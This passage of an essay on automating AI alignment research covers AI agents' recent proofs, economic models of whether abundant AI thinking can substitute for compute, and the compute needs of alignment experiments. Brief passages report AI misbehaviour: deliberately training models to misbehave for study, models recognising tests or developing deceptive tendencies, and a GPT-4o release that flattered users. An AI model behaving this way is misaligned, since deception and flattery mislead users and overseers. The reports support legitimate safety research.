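About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 found the answer: a smooth outside force acting on a fluid at rest can make its speed grow without limit in a finite time. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

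If all 10,000 agents had worked from start to finish, their combined working time would have been about a century. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) needed less than a week to solve another famous problem, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean verified it.

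These results show that abundant AI thinking can solve hard, well-stated problems within days. They also count against part of the stacking argument, since thousands of agents combined their work on a single question. It is less clear how much adding agents helped, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group. A group of 1,000 agents might have needed ten times as long, or hardly any longer.

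### Who stated the problem?

"Insight" can mean finding an idea, recognising that it is good, or stating the right problem. The history of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture helps to distinguish these meanings.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer. That question is hard to attack directly. Other researchers had shown that if a quantum computer reads the data *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the data, of degree at most 2*T*. In 2009, Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that in any such polynomial, at least one bit has

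influence ≥ a fixed power of (v/d)

Here *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value, *d* is its degree, and a bit's influence is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. The bound does not depend on the number of bits.

They then proved that this would answer the original question. An ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those remaining, and so on until the rest had little effect on the answer. It could then predict the quantum computer's probable answer without reading exponentially more data than the quantum one.

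Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that some of the people who worked on the conjecture barely cared about quantum computing and just wanted to solve the problem about polynomials. Restating the question as a problem about polynomials had opened it to anyone with the right mathematics, rather than just a few specialists. Seventeen years later, an AI found a proof, which Lean confirmed. The AI built partly on other mathematicians' ideas, and two people had already stated the problem and shown why it mattered.

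The Navier–Stokes result also had human ideas behind it. Most experts leave the outside force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow breaks down. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might be enough to break the equations. The solution by OpenAI's agents relies on such a force, and the agents could have seen this work because they could read a stored copy of the internet. The astrophysicist Adam Frank makes the general point in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that people gave the AIs both the problems and the history of earlier work on them.

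Once somebody has stated a problem well, finding the idea can now be easy. In July 2026, two teams started from the same talk about an open problem in quantum cryptography and used the same AI model. They posted proofs of the same result about three hours apart, and both papers credit the model with the central idea, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*.

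None of this proves that AI cannot state good problems. The reported runs started with a problem that their organisers wanted solved, so they hardly tested whether the agents could have chosen one themselves. Such a test would also be difficult to judge, because mathematicians may take years to find out whether a new question was worth asking, whereas Lean can check a proof in hours.

Producing many answers may not supply new concepts either. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories say that their main goal is "conceptual understanding and insight", and that AI companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new methods and ideas (quoted in Pachter (2026), *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*). Alignment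 researchers could sometimes use a theorem they didn't fully understand, but if they lack concepts, they would need to understand the theorem too.

### Which alignment work looks like this?

A new nonprofit called Resolution is betting that much of alignment work can be done as mathematics. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. They think theory will help them decide which automated research to pursue, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that AI can now make real progress on theory, and that theory offers more ways to check an answer than raising a benchmark score does.

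Owen Cotton-Barratt's view that theoretical work has little checkable signal contradicts this less than it seems to, because theory includes both proving theorems and deciding which ones are worth proving. Resolution can check the proofs by machine, while Cotton-Barratt's worry applies to the choice of concepts.

*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes an early Resolution project that used AI to formalize a known theorem in Lean. The theorem concerns the geometry of singularities (places where a shape is not smooth). It matters for singular learning theory, a theory of how well a neural network handles new data, based on how its error changes with its parameters. A researcher and some agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Other agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution says it has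 already used the resulting library to extend parts of the theory.

This kind of work can clearly go much faster with more AI. But Lean only checks whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Suppose a theorem states that any model trained under condition A will never deceive its supervisors. A valid proof would not establish that condition A describes a real model, or that the formal definition of deception covers everything people mean by the word. Someone might be able to prove facts about a particular network, since a network is a mathematical object, but they could not prove in the same way that their description of its users and surroundings matches the world.

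*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* states that a proof assistant cannot guarantee that a formal statement means what the mathematician meant. For Navier–Stokes this problem is manageable, because the official prize rules specify in detail what counts as a solution. Alignment has no such rules, and writing them would be a large part of the work.

A question from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) illustrates how much remains unstated. Networks with the same design can turn out differently after training. One memorises its examples while another learns a general rule, and one might use tools harmlessly while another develops deceptive tendencies. UK AISI asks which large-scale variables distinguish these outcomes, much as temperature and pressure distinguish ice from steam. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, a measure from singular learning theory. AI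 agents could prove many theorems about it, but researchers would have to study actual networks to find out whether it predicts deception.

Other theorists have started by writing a precise conjecture. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory, adopted the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. 4o4-ai's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes how the centre turned this into a formal statement about reversible circuits, a simple kind of computation that can run backwards. An AI could attack this conjecture much as PSI's system attacked the one about polynomials. A proof would support the centre's approach to explaining what happens inside neural networks, but it would not show how well results about reversible circuits carry over to a trained language model.

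Researchers disagree about how much depends on this sort of foundation. In a 2026 debate about *PSA*, an essay arguing that almost nobody is working on alignment, one commenter said that dismissing incremental progress would be a huge mistake. The commenter also thought people underrate foundational work, because there is a real chance that other methods will stop working as AI improves very quickly.

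The mathematical results have also made some people more hopeful about automating alignment. Snider (2026) points out in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, working for weeks with little supervision. Snider argues that an AI that can do this might be able to work out what billions of features inside a neural network do.

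A commenter replied that this depends on whether there is anything to find, since lasting alignment of a superintelligence may be impossible. Mathematicians can settle such doubts by proving or disproving a claim. OpenAI, for example, had some agents try to prove that flows stay smooth while others tried to show that they break down. For alignment, somebody would first have to define "lasting alignment" precisely enough for an agent to prove or disprove that it is possible.

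## How much faster can research go if thinking is abundant and compute is fixed?

Proving a theorem takes little more than thinking and a way to check the proof. Most research on AI models also needs experiments, which run on chips, and adding automated researchers does not give a developer more chips. How much the extra thinking helps depends on how far it can replace experiments.

People who forecast AI progress have borrowed economists' standard formula for this sort of trade-off, mostly to study whether AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware, a scenario called a "software intelligence explosion". Their work is about making AI more capable, not alignment.

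### A formula with a ceiling

In the formula, Y is the pace of research, K is compute for experiments and L is thinking:

Y = [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r)

All three equal 1 today, so Y = 10 means that research goes ten times as fast as now. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution:

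s = 1/(1 − r)

If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab minimizing its research costs will use about s% more compute per researcher. If s is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If s is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other. At s = 0, they are useful only in a fixed ratio, like lorries and drivers.

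To find the limit, keep K at 1 and let L grow. The formula becomes Y = [a + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r). When r is negative, L^r gets smaller as L gets larger, and with unlimited thinking it shrinks to nothing. That leaves

highest possible Y = a^(1/r)

If a is 0.5 and r is −1, Y can't exceed 2, so even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would only double the pace. The table gives the pace for other values of r, with a still at 0.5. The 900-fold column matches the earlier scenario of 30 fast-thinking copies of each employee.

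| r | s | 10 times the thinking | 900 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

(At r = 0 the formula turns into a simpler one, Y = K^a L^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.)

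With ten times as much thinking, research goes 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast for every r from −0.4 to 0. A lab in the early stages of automation could therefore see this speedup and still have little idea whether its pace would eventually level off at 6 times the original or keep rising without limit.

The ceiling also depends heavily on a, which gets much less attention. If a lab spends its money efficiently, a equals compute's current share of its research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If a were two thirds instead of a half, the ceiling for r = −0.2 would fall from 32 to under 8.

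### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated research compute per employee and the cost of an employee relative to compute. s is the slope of the line relating the two on logarithmic axes. They estimated it at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

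Whitfill and Wu then measured the compute input by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning experiments on models close in size to the largest being trained. They did this because, as the largest models grow, a useful test of a new idea may need a larger model too. They calculated the number by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used for training. With this measure, they estimated s at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra thinking would add nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

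The same facts can support both answers. In a hypothetical case, the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. Compute per employee rose by a larger factor than its price fell, so compute and employees look like substitutes (the elasticity of substitution is s = log 100 / log 10 = 2).

Over the same period, the company's largest training run grows 300-fold. Even with cheaper chips, an experiment of that size costs 30 times as much as before, and the company runs only a third as many per employee. The number of experiments per employee falls much less than their price rises, so experiments and employees look like complements (s = log 3 / log 30, or about 0.3).

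Whitfill and Wu show that if s is below 1, a software intelligence explosion can happen only if new ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Ideas would have to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set off the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If s is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

The paper does not settle which of the two versions is correct. The first is based on better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

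### How good are the data?

The research compute figures are the weakest. The news site The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year, which they call a significant limitation.

A constant ratio of research compute to training compute weakens the second version most, because that version uses this ratio as the number of near-frontier experiments. The number therefore never changes, and the estimate near zero contains no information about how many experiments anyone ran. The estimate comes from how headcounts changed with prices and the size of training runs.

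Later figures also conflict with the ratio itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, instead of a third as much. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that before the final run companies also use compute to generate synthetic data and to train models they never release, and others might count part of that as training.

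The method compares changes, so an error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if it were the same factor everywhere. But the estimates are wrong if the ratio has shifted over the years, and outsiders can't tell whether it has.

The other figures have problems too. The headcounts include people who do no research. For some companies and years, the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor, and the authors had to guess which chips each company used.

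Whitfill and Wu say that their results stay qualitatively similar when they vary the data, but in one check, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. The margin of error includes 1, and a value of 0.89 would still allow research to go about 300 times as fast if a is 0.5. Compute would then be a very weak bottleneck, though this estimate is much less reassuring than 2.58.

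Both of them also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive. That seems right. The 2025 study is most useful for identifying the main point of disagreement, which is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Can manufacturing tell us anything?

Others have taken a value of s from estimates for other parts of the economy. An Epoch AI post quoted by Tom Davidson of Forethought uses one study of US manufacturing, which put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson says economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

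Davidson thinks these estimates deserve little weight here. The ratio of labour to capital in the underlying data typically varies only about twofold, while a forecast about AI researchers requires extrapolating the formula over several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their own work within days or weeks.

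These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of 6. But stretching the formula could cause an error in either direction, so the true ceiling could also be lower.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson's more important reasons are that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run smaller experiments and use the chips more efficiently. They could test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. They could also design experiments better, stop the unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient.

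After thinking through such measures and discussing them with AI researchers, Davidson concluded that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is rather doubtful. He therefore puts r between −0.2 and 0. Because he infers r from the ceiling, the formula adds no independent support for the ceiling. Davidson says a sceptic could reasonably hold that the measures would run out sooner, and so accept a lower ceiling and a lower r.

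More efficient algorithms could also speed up research when compute is fixed. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability on the same chips.

A sceptic can answer that the lab will also use the better algorithm for its largest model. The frontier then advances exactly as fast as the compute needed for a given experiment falls, so the number of near-frontier experiments the lab can run stays the same. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their second version.

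Davidson has two replies. Researchers may not need near-frontier experiments if they can learn enough from smaller ones. And over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

The historical argument is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously in those years, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found pretraining algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient per year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the frontier. Improvements that mainly help large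 models would be less useful to a lab whose models had stopped growing.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes a similar argument from history. Software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware let researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, software would improve more slowly without new hardware. But the rates could also be similar because a growing industry put more money and people into both.

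Epoch AI also measured how hard it is to keep finding improvements. If AI is to keep accelerating its own improvement, each doubling of research effort has to produce more than one doubling of efficiency. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Each doubling of effort on Stockfish produced about 0.83 of a doubling in efficiency, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above 1. In four other areas of software, the central estimates were above 1 but were based on much weaker data.

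For its Stockfish figure, Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The figure therefore describes the returns to more experiments, but doesn't show what more thinking would achieve with the same number of tests.

### One route or several?

The formula assumes that the scarcest input limits how fast research can go. Davidson objects that AI can be improved in several ways, and that it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute bottleneck. Researchers might get a long way by extrapolating from small experiments, writing better software around existing models, or having models produce their own training data.

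This works if the routes are alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens if they are parts of the same process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that step's compute to zero, the total falls only by half. Progress comes in a "growth spurt" and then stalls until somebody improves the other step. Some steps are also close to their natural limits. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the chip better can at most double its speed.

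Davidson thinks compute is unlikely to block a software explosion at first but could well do so after the amount of thinking has grown by a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He also says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with Epoch AI about the overall conclusion.

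### Later models

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns the 900-fold scenario into a forecast. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the average was 14. Forethought settled on an initial speed-up in software progress of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

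That median is weak evidence about the ceiling. If a is 0.5, a speed-up of 8 from 900 times as much thinking implies an r of about −0.25 and a ceiling of 16. The same speed-up fits equally well with r = 0 and a weight of about 0.7 on compute, which implies no ceiling. Forethought's model, which assumes r = 0, gives a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would.

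Davidson co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and many universities. The paper describes the evidence on compute as "mixed". Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may get better at it. Using estimates of the returns to research, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated AI research could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, but the calculation leaves out any bottleneck from compute. They add that the estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly and may therefore attribute to software some gains that were due to hardware.

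Other recent models make a similar simplification. They describe thinking in more detail than earlier models but mostly set aside compute for experiments, the input in dispute. In Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the amount of AI thinking equals compute multiplied by efficiency, and compute stays constant. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence, and so is something of a lower bound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, which gives a lab more AI research from each chip, from capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. It also leaves compute for experiments to future research.

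They also leave out the chips needed to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The table above keeps compute for experiments (K) at 1 as thinking grows. If a lab moved half its experimental chips to running AI researchers, K would fall to 0.5 and every ceiling in the table would halve.

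Cunningham and colleagues use a method that doesn't require a value for r. They estimate that research has to become about 15% more productive for each point that models gain on Epoch AI's capability index if progress is to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Its engineers reported becoming about four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably even further below 15%. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

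Even with unlimited chips, time would still limit research. The formula leaves out delays, so it implies that a sudden increase in thinking speeds up research immediately. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity will not double within ten minutes however many engineers join the team.

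Trammell therefore adds a third input, the tools that let many researchers work in parallel. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, progress speeds up once and then continues at a steady rate.

### Experiments on research itself

Researchers could test how far thinking can replace compute by varying the two separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, and measure each team's progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI agents instead. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents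 stop helping.

The cheapest of Cunningham and colleagues' suggestions is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Their answers could give a fair idea of a, the weight of compute, but would hardly help with r. With a = 0.5, doubling the researchers alone speeds up research by 38% if r is −0.4 and by 41% if r is 0, a difference no manager could detect. With 100 times as many researchers, research would go about 4 times as fast if r is −0.4 and 10 times as fast if r is 0, but no manager has any experience of that, so only an experiment with agents could show which is right.

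None of these studies estimates the elasticity for alignment research, and there may be no published estimate. Whitfill and Wu's method needs only staff numbers, wages, compute and prices, so a company could in principle apply it to its own alignment teams. But the method assumes that whoever does the research buys the cheapest mix of inputs. Alignment teams often have to work with whatever share of the chips their company gives them. Their mix would then reflect the company's priorities more than the needs of the research.

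An experiment that varied the number of agents and the number of chips independently would avoid this problem. The researchers in the two Anthropic studies already controlled both. Their setup would give a rough value of s for problems with an automatic score, though probably a favourable one, because the models were small and stayed the same size throughout. For alignment problems that appear only in the most capable models, the near-zero estimate may be more relevant.

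## How much compute, time and access do alignment experiments need?

Alignment experiments differ so much in the resources they need that a single elasticity might not mean much. Some need no chips beyond those that already run a commercial chatbot. Others need thousands of chip-hours for one result, or can't start until a developer has trained its next model.

### What different experiments cost

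Behavioural tests usually need the least compute, because the researcher sends prompts to a model that has already been trained and scores the replies. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a stress test of AI models that judge safety, accessed its models over the internet and needed no GPUs of its own. The statistics took minutes on one ordinary processor. People also had to check that rewritten test material was equivalent to the original, and the researchers had to regenerate some rewrites that failed.

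Fine-tuning a small model costs little more. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, used two H100 chips for all its experiments. In the ten-failures study, each of the agents' repair attempts took half an hour on one chip, which costs $1.50 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed throughout this section.

How much compute interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) needs depends on whether the aim is to answer one question about a model or to list everything in it. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study, one agent trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish true answers from false ones. The agent used the probe to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust. The method recovered 0.93 of the performance gap, and each training run took under two hours. Anthropic researchers who extracted millions of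 concepts from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 thought that finding all of the model's concepts would take much more compute than training the model had.

Changes to pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, take far more compute. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary version chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a version in which invented documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the training text. Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, as much chip time as 40,000 of the agents' half-hour repairs.

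Another of the four versions was trained on invented documents about AIs behaving badly. It chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, but it was no worse than the ordinary version on scenarios the documents had not covered. After the usual safety training, it behaved better than the ordinary version. Researchers often deliberately train a model to misbehave so they can study a failure or check whether their tests would catch it. Getting the misbehavior they want can therefore take several attempts, which is a good reason to fine-tune an existing model where that is enough.

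Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. A team that starts from a saved copy of the model could therefore test a new set of documents with perhaps 2,000 H100-hours. But Tice and colleagues needed the full runs to find out that this shortcut worked.

Experiments on frontier models can be fast. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8, it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, or a little over an hour each. The experiment was hard to copy because only Anthropic had access to the unfinished model.

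Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its better attempts, can take much longer. The model has to finish a round of attempts before it can learn from them. If each attempt takes eight hours and the model needs 100 rounds, training takes at least 800 hours, or 33 days, however many chips the developer has. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives the real example of debate, a method in which AI models argue in front of a judge. Google DeepMind's work on debate has gone slowly despite very strong teams with access to automation, partly because the training involves many turns and gives sparse, unreliable rewards.

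Watching a model in use takes little extra compute, but it can take the longest. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. That failure was common and easy to see. To be 95% confident that a rare failure happens less than once in a million conversations, a developer needs about three million conversations without a case. A popular chatbot can supply those quickly, but a failure that appears only after a model has worked with the same person for six months will take at least that long to observe.

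The table puts these kinds of work roughly in order of cost. The figures without a study behind them are rough guesses.

| Kind of work | Compute per experiment | Time per experiment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Only what the model needs to reply | Minutes to hours | Permission to send prompts |
| Fine-tuning a small model | 0.5 chip-hours in the ten-failures study | Half an hour | An open model |
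| Interpretability | From one probe to more than the model's own training | Hours to months | The model's parameters |
| Training a model to misbehave | Little with fine-tuning, 20,000 chip-hours with pretraining | Hours to days | An open model, or a cluster of chips |
| Changing pretraining | 2,000 to 20,000 chip-hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Up to three days on 256 chips | Training data and a cluster |
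| Reinforcement learning on a frontier model | Up to a large share of a developer's chips | Days to months | The developer's own training system |
| Observation in deployment | Little extra | Days to many months | Records of real use |

### Side by side or one after another?

A thousand chips running for 48 hours provide 48,000 chip-hours. That is enough for 96,000 half-hour runs if scoring happens elsewhere, but only two of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs. A test that needs a three-month training run still takes three months, even if the lab completes millions of small runs in the meantime.

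Two quantities set the minimum time for any set of experiments:

shortest possible time = the larger of W/C and L

W is the total chip-hours the experiments need, C is the number of chips, and L is the time taken by the longest chain of experiments in which each must wait for the one before. If the 96,000 half-hour runs are independent, W/C is 48 hours and L is half an hour, so doubling the number of chips halves the time. If every run depends on the previous result, L is 48,000 hours, or about five and a half years, and 999 of the 1,000 chips are idle.

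Most research falls in between. The five agents in the ten-failures study trained models at the same time, but each looked at the others' results before its next attempt. With thousands of agents, a lab could try many more ideas in each round but could still fit at most 96 half-hour rounds into 48 hours.

Researchers can study different failures, test different repairs, repeat runs of the same repair and hold thousands of audit conversations in parallel. Tice and colleagues could have trained all their versions at the same time, but they had to finish pretraining before they could test whether the effect survived safety training. (It did. After safety training, 9% of the improved model's choices were misaligned, compared with 34% of the ordinary model's.) Similarly, researchers can't test a repair on the next generation of models until one exists.

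More chips can also shorten a single training run, but only up to a point. Training updates a model's parameters many times in sequence, and the chips have to exchange results at each update. As more chips are added, they spend more of their time waiting for one another's results.

### Does alignment research need frontier models?

Many people in the field think most safety research uses little compute. If they are right, adding many automated researchers should help alignment more than capabilities, because capabilities research would run short of chips first.

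*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to compare the two by rating each area from 1 to 10. A high rating means compute limits progress very little and extra labour would help a lot.

| Safety research | Rating | Capabilities research | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10.0 | Software around AI agents | 6.6 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 8.1 | Training efficiency | 5.3 |
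| Interpretability | 7.9 | Training after pretraining | 4.4 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 7.6 | Producing training data | 3.9 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable models) | 6.8 | Pretraining algorithms | 2.1 |

The safety areas average 8.1 and the capabilities areas 4.5. These scores are one person's judgements after about a week's thought, averaged with ratings from three AI models. They also leave out how well the work can be split into parallel parts, so an area with a high rating could still involve many experiments that have to be run one after another.

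Despite these ratings, the assessment predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before most areas of safety research do. The main reason is feedback, meaning how easily a researcher can tell whether something worked. Safety areas average 3.4 for feedback and capabilities areas average 7.5. The assessment gives compute and feedback equal weight, and several smaller factors also favour capabilities. If the other weights stayed the same, compute's weight would have to slightly more than double for the two groups to score equally. Someone who expects a severe chip shortage could reasonably weight compute that heavily and reach the opposite forecast.

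A bigger problem is that the ratings describe the research people do now. Researchers with few chips choose questions that need few chips, so the small amount of compute used in published work is weak evidence of what they would do with more. The interpretability researchers who wanted more compute than it took to train their model are one example. Agents may also quickly answer the questions that need little compute, leaving the ones that need a lot.

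The opposing view is that the decisive experiments need frontier models. Anthropic has long given this as one of its reasons for building them. Some failures may appear only in a model capable enough to plan over long periods or recognise when someone is testing it, and more runs on a two-billion-parameter model would not reveal those failures.

Even so, researchers might need few experiments on frontier models. Africa, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports second-hand that Anthropic tends to prefer ten experiments on weak models to one expensive experiment on a large one. If small experiments can narrow a thousand ideas down to five, the lab has to test only those five on its best model.

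The requirements probably depend mainly on whether researchers can study a failure by modifying an existing frontier model. If they can, they need access to the model and a modest number of chips. Each attempt with Sonnet 5, for example, took only a little over an hour because Anthropic had already done the pretraining. If the failure comes from pretraining itself, or from months of reinforcement learning, researchers may have to repeat that stage to test a repair. That could take a large share of the developer's compute for a few months, so the developer might be willing to do it only once per generation of models.

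### How much compute do developers give to safety?

Developers publish very little about how much compute their safety research uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026. That week may not be typical, and a company has some freedom in what it counts as safety, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

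In modelling an AI company, Gan assumes that 50% of all compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Safety therefore gets about 9% of research compute (5 out of 55), compared with Anthropic's figure of 6%. If Anthropic divided its compute between research and customers in the same way, 6% of its research compute would be about 3% of its total. The true share may be slightly higher, because Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27–38% of its compute spending.

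Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025. Even 3% of a million is 30,000 H100s, enough to complete 36 pretraining runs like Tice and colleagues' or 1.4 million half-hour repairs every day. Compute is therefore unlikely to limit experiments on small models at Anthropic.

Frontier-scale training needs far more compute. If a run takes 100,000 chips three months (an invented figure), a safety team with 30,000 chips would need ten months for it and could run nothing else in that time. Outside the big companies, even the smaller experiments are expensive. One of Tice and colleagues' runs would cost $60,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

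A promise of compute can also become a smaller share of a company's total over time. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% covered only the computing power it had already secured. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If OpenAI's grew at the same rate, the promised amount would have been about 0.6% of its total three years later. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that the alignment team had sometimes struggled for compute.

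Headcounts and publication counts are no better as measures of effort. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", but a small team can use many chips, and agents further weaken the link between staff and output. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts publications but calls the connection between that count and real effort dubious.

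It is also unclear how much more compute would help. Gan assumes that half of what a company currently learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for instance because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the chips:

learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(new share / old share)

Doubling the share then raises learning by about 21%, and quadrupling it raises learning by 50%. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they would be too low for a team that has slightly too few chips to run its next experiment, since doubling its chips might make that experiment possible.

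### What the agents themselves use

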